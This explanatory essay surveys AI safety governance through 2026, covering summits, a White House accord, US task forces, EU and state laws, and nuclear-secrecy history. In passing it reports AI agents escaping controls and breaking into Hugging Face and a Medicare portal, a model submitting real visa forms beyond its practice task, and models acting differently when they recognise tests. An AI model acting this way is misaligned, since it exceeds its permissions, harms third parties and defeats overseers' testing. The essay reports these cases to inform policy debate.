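The names of the summits changed too. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their institutes in a network. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit.

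The summits changed direction most sharply in Paris. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

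The Indian hosts in Delhi were mainly interested in what AI could do for poorer countries, and made safe and trusted AI one of seven themes. More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States as well as China. AI companies promised to share anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages. These promises are useful but have little to do with losing control of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

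The number of countries endorsing each summit's main declaration roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, while attention to catastrophe shrank. One reason is that more countries came, and governments with no AI industry have more immediate worries than superintelligence. Those worries are legitimate, and a summit of 28 countries could never represent the rest. But the countries where companies build the most capable models also lost interest, even though the danger had become more immediate for them since 2023. The network of institutes dropped "safety" from its name too, when its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

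The most durable product of the Bletchley summit is probably the assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs. About 30 countries nominate experts to advise on it. Like the UN climate panel's reports, it summarises the evidence and recommends no policies. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two short updates appeared between the full editions because a yearly report was going out of date too quickly. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the second edition. Bengio's group published it anyway, because no single government controls the project.

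In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a second panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report every year. It also agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI. The panel gives countries outside the Bletchley group a say in what counts as evidence, which may make them more willing to accept that evidence. But two panels now summarise much the same research, and the United States, which hosts most of the leading companies, has supported neither of the latest efforts.

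### China's own measures

Chinese officials have more direct control over AI than Western ones, and they had it before the Bletchley summit. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and register the service, and 302 services had done so by the end of 2024. The official testing standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and also including discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. Testing to this standard reveals much more about what a model will say about the Communist Party than about whether it would resist being switched off.

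Chinese officials have paid increasing attention to the risk of losing control of AI. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. That September a government-backed standards committee published a safety governance framework, and the second version, published a year later, discusses AI escaping human control in more detail. In 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency response plan. China's counterpart to the foreign institutes is an association of existing universities and laboratories, rather than a single testing institute like Britain's. Its members launched it in Paris in 2025.

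Abroad, China presents itself as the country that wants international rules. In July 2025, days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. The proposal could still be sincere even though it serves China's interests, as China is slightly behind and wants access to foreign technology. The United States and China have reached one specific agreement about AI and catastrophe. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later.

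### The White House accord

Trump's second administration began by treating AI safety mainly as an obstacle. The first AI risk it took seriously was hacking. In July 2026 it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and more incidents followed. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September Trump still called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Fifteen days later he met AI executives at the White House and published an accord on the safety of their products.

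Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists the signatories. They were the chief executives Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The companies agreed on four practices:

- **Internal controls** that track what a model can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check its alignment and stop it from launching cyberattacks.
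- **A dedicated team** to run those controls.
- **An external auditor** to verify that they work.
- **An independent committee of the board** to read the auditor's reports and see that the company fixes what is wrong.

Most of these companies already had controls of the first kind. Deutscher points out that OpenAI had one that was supposed to keep its model off the web, and that the model got round it before the Hugging Face break-in. The auditor and the committee are more interesting because it is clear whether a company has them, whereas many of the promises companies made to Biden in 2023 were too vague to check. The weakness of outside auditors is familiar from accountancy, where they depend on fees from the firms they check.

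The accord is not legally binding. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and argued that their models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. But the accord itself relies on outside auditors, and the British institute has been examining such models for three years. A *New York Times* report published as the executives met, which Duball cites, also cast doubt on self-policing. It said that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident.

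Reactions depended largely on whether people saw the accord as a first step or a substitute. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) that the accord is in many ways positive but leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

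Trump also signed an order that day requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" in official documents. The American government now uses Bostrom's term for any AI system, including those that sort its mail.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they answer to Trump and his chief of staff and are to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Vance, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and the investor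 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, are also members, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

Trump did not say what powers the Super Intelligence Force would have. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Clayton expected oversight to develop through discussion, as it did when banks developed risk models with their regulators. Those regulators can also fine banks, as Clayton knows from having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. He regards speed as a form of safety, because "the risk of not being first is high". People founded OpenAI and Anthropic on the same argument, and it has the same flaw when applied to a country.

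The Force adopted a charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members agreed that the president's science advisers will write a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use research, and "model control and accountability". The White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

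Even so, the third item on that list is loss of control, described in different words. Federal officials had advised ten years earlier that this risk should hardly affect policy. The administration asked its scientists to study it shortly after the president called the fear a hoax.

### Who has to report an incident?

In the Force's first case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Officials processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

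The Force's leaders responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They put Michael in charge of a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The day after the October meeting, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary advice for companies on preparing for incidents.

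Companies have been slow to report incidents when reporting was voluntary. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox, for which it later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's attacks on three companies, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Fischer and Presta also point out that no federal law clearly requires an American company to report that its AI has broken out, so the "must" in the Force's statement is effectively a request.

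The European Union's AI Office is different because it has statutory authority. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether the law covered the incident is disputed, but OpenAI has to answer the office's questions in the meantime.

The American administration prefers to rely on the courts rather than on rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes its embrace of legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects fights over who pays. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet, since a frank report to the government could help the people who sue them. The Force has faced a similar problem with the victims of attacks. On 12 November its members discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure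 to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, notes that the American law behind such information-sharing was due to expire the following month. Nobody seems to have offered AI developers similar protection.

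The Justice Department has also set up a body with a confusingly similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Its job is to stop "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). Prosecutors are well suited to dealing with misuse, where there is a person to charge, but they are less help when a model does something nobody told it to do.

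Trump's position has softened but is not settled. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

On 3 December the Force's leaders and the companies set deadlines for the accord's four central goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls these deadlines the first of their kind. The companies have until the end of the month to hire their external auditors. If a company misses that date, the government can complain, but the accord provides no penalty.

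## Why has binding law come slowly?

A few new laws carry penalties, unlike the White House accord. The European Union's rules for the most capable models took effect in August 2025, California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Congress has passed no comparable law.

### How the EU came to regulate general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and organised it around uses of AI. The Act would ban a few uses, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and set strict rules for others, such as sorting job applicants. The model behind ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem, sort job applicants or explain how to grow a virus. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, legislators had to write new rules for such models while still negotiating the original proposal.

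France, Germany and Italy nearly prevented binding duties in November 2023, when they proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising young developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while the two companies were trying to catch up with American ones.

Negotiators compromised that December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If the model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the EU's AI Office can also designate models below that threshold as posing one.

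The Act describes these duties only in general terms, and a Code of Practice gives the details. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply. The code requires signatories to use outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a heated argument over this requirement. Industry said it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the technical safety measures, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

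The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, but the AI Office could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. Its investigation of OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in is an early test of its powers. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which were due in August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 after businesses complained about costs and missing technical standards, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone the rules until December 2027. The rules covering biased hiring software will therefore take effect later than those covering catastrophic risks.

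### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked each developer every year, and the attorney general could have sued violators. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill overbearing.

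Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with Andrew Ng, Nancy Pelosi and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The legislature passed the bill, but Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only large, expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical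 evidence and science".

The first objection is a reason to broaden the law, while the second is a reason to narrow it. A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold for training compute and an added revenue test that exempts even more developers from its main duties. The earlier bill's focus on large models was therefore probably not his decisive reason for vetoing it.

### What survived in California and New York

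After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academic leaders for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), favoured openness over prohibitions. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test models, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that somebody collect reports of accidents.

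Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework, the kind of policy that Anthropic and others had already adopted voluntarily. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and report serious incidents. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, ban on dangerous releases and duties on computing providers. Legislators added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. But SB 53 was the first of these bills to list loss of control among the risks that developers must consider.

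In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with California's, almost word for word. Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new state office with the power to write rules, but lost the ban on unsafe releases.

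| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Outside audits or evaluations | Every year | Optional, but the developer must disclose its choice | Same as California | In the voluntary code, with exceptions |
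| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power over dangerous releases | Ban | None | None | Regulator can demand withdrawal |
| Largest fine | 30% of the model's computing cost | $1 million | $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover |

Illinois has since passed a third state law, SB 315, which does require outside audits. New York is preparing to enforce its own law. In November 2026 its attorney general announced an enforcement unit, and the new office began registering large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

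The main legal change is that a company must now follow the safety framework it publishes, though it can still rewrite that framework. The law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that a developer in New York need only publish a major change, with its reasons, within 30 days. California has the same rule, which was already in force in February 2026 and did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause that month.

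The definition of an incident is also narrow. In New York, loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get round controls counts if it clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the model does so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, so the company's lawyers could argue that a similar escape need not be reported. California's protection for whistleblowers also has a gap. It covers employees who warn the government or their own managers, but the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals was about what researchers had told METR, a private organisation.

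*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works when a company is keeping a secret, but that a company may publish everything it knows and still mislead people if its model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. Outsiders still need the published results to notice such problems, but Rost's argument strengthens the case for the outside evaluators that California and New York left optional.

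### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal law can pre-empt, or replace, state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that clause. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

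The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, joined in on 1 July 2026 by proposing a policy statement under which federal rules would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out that argument and notes that none of the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws over the past year was a statute.

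Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law. The lawsuits may have contributed to that decision.

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws for three years. In July they introduced a narrower one, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish how they manage risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in those three areas, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let states keep stronger rules. The FRONTIER Act has not become law. *11 AI Bills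 Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Four explanations for the slow pace

The clearest evidence is for industry lobbying. Draft bills in California and New York required outside audits, but the requirements were dropped after companies objected. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress.

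But the fund began only in August 2025, so it cannot explain California's veto in 2024 or Europe's compromise in 2023. The industry is also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Nor does money decide everything, since the ten-year ban on state laws got only one vote in the Senate. Lobbying explains what legislators cut from the bills better than it explains the lack of a federal law.

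Disagreement among experts gave politicians a respectable reason to wait. Hinton and Ng are both distinguished computer scientists, so a governor with letters from both could not settle the matter by deferring to experts. Bommasani and colleagues reported that some experts thought the most serious risks were decades away, while others thought AI could cause large-scale harm to society within months. Experts on both sides could agree that governments needed better information, and the law that passed was mostly about information.

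Even so, the evidence of danger grew between the veto of SB 1047 and the passage of SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and signs that models could detect when they were being evaluated. If uncertainty had been the main obstacle, SB 53 should have been stricter than SB 1047, but it was weaker.

Fear of losing to China matters most in Washington. In testimony to Congress, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a patchwork of state rules would be like "shooting ourselves in the foot" in what some call an AI cold war (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills nationwide. But most of those bills have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the state laws that do are very similar to one another. China itself vets chatbots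 before their release. Newsom did not mention China in his veto message, but he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The French and German governments worried about American competitors. In all these places, politicians wanted to protect a local industry.

Writing rules for a technology that keeps changing is also hard. All these laws use the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a rough measure of its danger. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a very capable model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. New York's legislators added a clause to cover small models that learn from larger ones, then dropped it. Developers have also learned to improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it is used, which a measure of training doesn't include.

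This difficulty explains much of the delay in Europe, where ChatGPT disrupted a draft that was already a year and a half old. It does not explain why later legislators were slow, because they could copy earlier rules. The American threshold of 10²⁶ came from President Biden's 2023 order, and Hochul took nearly her whole proposal from California. The EU had also partly solved the problem by letting its AI Office designate dangerous models below the threshold. An early version of SB 53 contained a weaker form of this power, but legislators removed it.

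None of the four explains Congress's failure very well. After the veto, Wiener blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis around regulating the tech industry", according to Legal Dive. Congress has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, which doesn't require lawmakers to form a view on superintelligence.

### Do early rules protect large firms?

Opponents of early regulation argue that rules help the companies they are supposed to restrain. A safety plan and an audit cost roughly the same whether a developer earns $10 million or $10 billion, so only large firms can easily afford them. Large firms can also help write the standards. On this view, Sam Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency should have made people suspicious. Opponents also argue that because no AI catastrophe has happened yet, legislators have to guess which precautions would prevent one. If they guess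 wrong, companies may spend years obeying rules that protect nobody, while better ideas from small competitors never reach the market.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely address the concern about small firms, because a developer with less than $500 million in yearly revenue does not have to publish a safety framework. But legislators cannot fully spare small developers and still cover every dangerous model. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that would be exempt from the main duties however capable its models were.

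Bommasani and colleagues answer the charge of speculation by arguing that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause terrible damage. The comparison makes the case for AI safety look stronger than it is, because physicists can calculate the effects of a bomb but nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of an AI system. A better reply is that incident reports and published tests supply the evidence that opponents say is missing, and cost little compared with training a large model. This reply defends SB 53 well, but it is a weaker defence of SB 1047, which would have let the state punish a company for misjudging a risk that experts could not agree on.

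### Using the laws that already exist

Regulators can sometimes act without a new statute. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how the company designs its models.

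The FTC is relying on its general power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that its safeguards work and its own records show otherwise, the agency can act without proving anything about superintelligence. It can also issue subpoenas, which a company cannot simply decline as it can the British testing institute's requests. But a deception case depends on what the company told its customers, so a developer that promises little has less to fear than one that publishes detailed commitments. Heavy use of this power could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer safety policies. The power also works best after something has gone wrong.

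Governments can apply other old laws much faster. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the American government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The administration opposed "onerous" rules for AI, but it could still restrict particular models when it saw a threat to national security. It could do this without a vote in Congress, but also without the public debate that a statute requires.

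### What the public wants

Most Americans say they want AI regulation. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Pew found that 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

Support for a particular bill depends much more on who asks. In August 2024, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 70% of Californian respondents supported SB 1047 and 13% opposed it. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. Few respondents can have known the bill's details, so both polls probably measured reactions to the pollster's description of it. People's feelings about the technology are also mixed. In a 2023 survey of 1,500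 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

Legislators have paid limited attention to these preferences. The Senate's 99–1 vote matched public opinion, but state officials from both parties had also lobbied hard to keep their powers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite several polls in its favour. Voters who favour regulation rarely choose a candidate because of it, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was seldom the main issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. Members of Congress seem to respond more readily when AI affects household costs. In the same week that Saxena found eleven AI bills waiting, the House passed one intended to make data centres pay for the new power they need.

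The election may still change the law, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. That makes Trahan's federal minimum more likely to pass, although a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress would also have to decide who judges whether a state's law is stronger than the federal one. A 72-hour reporting deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a law that requires audits is harder to rank against one with larger fines.

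## What does the attempt to control nuclear weapons suggest?

Sam Altman named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Nuclear history appeals to people who worry about AI because a few physicists saw the danger of nuclear weapons years before anybody could build one. These physicists first tried to keep their results secret.

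### Szilard's pact of silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If an atom released two neutrons after absorbing one, each of those could set off another atom, and so on. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting to make money. They also thought his scheme wouldn't work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

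In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on fission quiet. According to *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 article by the historian Spencer Weart, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Like Fermi, the AI researchers on the 2009 panel showed their caution by playing down the danger.

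By March 1939, experiments at Columbia had shown that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi still disliked secrecy but accepted his colleagues' wish to delay publication. Szilard's group then proposed to other laboratories that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to get credit for their discoveries, but that the journals hold the papers until everyone was sure they were harmless. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

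Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, agreed to support the secrecy pact. So did a rival group in Washington and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, although Bohr doubted it would work. Frédéric Joliot in Paris refused. He believed in open science, and he found it hard to believe everyone would keep a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, he might also lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American press release had also made it seem that the secret was already out.

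Joliot's team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. Scientists in Britain and Germany quickly alerted their governments, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later. One refusal was enough to defeat the scheme, though its success would probably only have bought time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that after hearing about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

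Secrecy worked better in 1940. As German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit used his place on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He promised that withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks Breit and his colleagues were censoring all American research on fission, without any government involvement. Physicists had already held back a paper whose author had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium.

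Weart thinks another withheld result might have changed the war. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi found in 1940 that carbon would work, and a senior colleague persuaded him not to publish. German physicists also measured carbon, got a discouraging result and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) casts doubt on this. Werner Heisenberg had predicted in 1939 the same value for carbon that Fermi measured, so the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's secret result. They lacked pure graphite, the form of carbon that reactors use. The best German graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The graphite that Fermi's suppliers developed for the first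 reactor contained the equivalent of 1.4 parts per million, largely because they used unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. By 1942 the German army knew about the boron but thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, studied Szilard's record for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusion that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Secrecy could also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

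The Manhattan Project was far more secretive than Szilard's pact, and Soviet spies still got into it. Ord concludes that nobody should plan to put off AI safety research until just before a powerful system arrives, because rivals would learn the key ideas and leave little time for it. Hatz (2025) reports this argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, along with a finding by the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Anthropic faced the same conflict between secrecy and trust in 2026, when it removed evidence from METR's report.

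### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. If that released enough heat to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. That summer Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how the physicists dealt with the problem.

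The calculation compares two rates. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while electrons in the air lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if

energy gained from fusion per second > energy lost as radiation per second.

Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, soon estimated that a bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. In 1946 Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in a secret report. When they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made ignition seem more likely, assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react about as often as their size allows. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could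 have heated the air enough to make the margin thin.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler comparison. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of the sun is about twenty times as hot, and even there the carbon would take several million years to burn up.

This reasoning was strong but theoretical. Scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee first measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse in the early 1950s, and found that they fuse less readily than Teller had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the scientists directly why the government wanted to know. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the 1946 report ends less confidently than it begins. It mentions a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and calls for further work.

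In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her in an interview that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* accepts the story because Compton never disputed it, although he died three years later. Bethe rejected it, writing in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoirs almost word for word.

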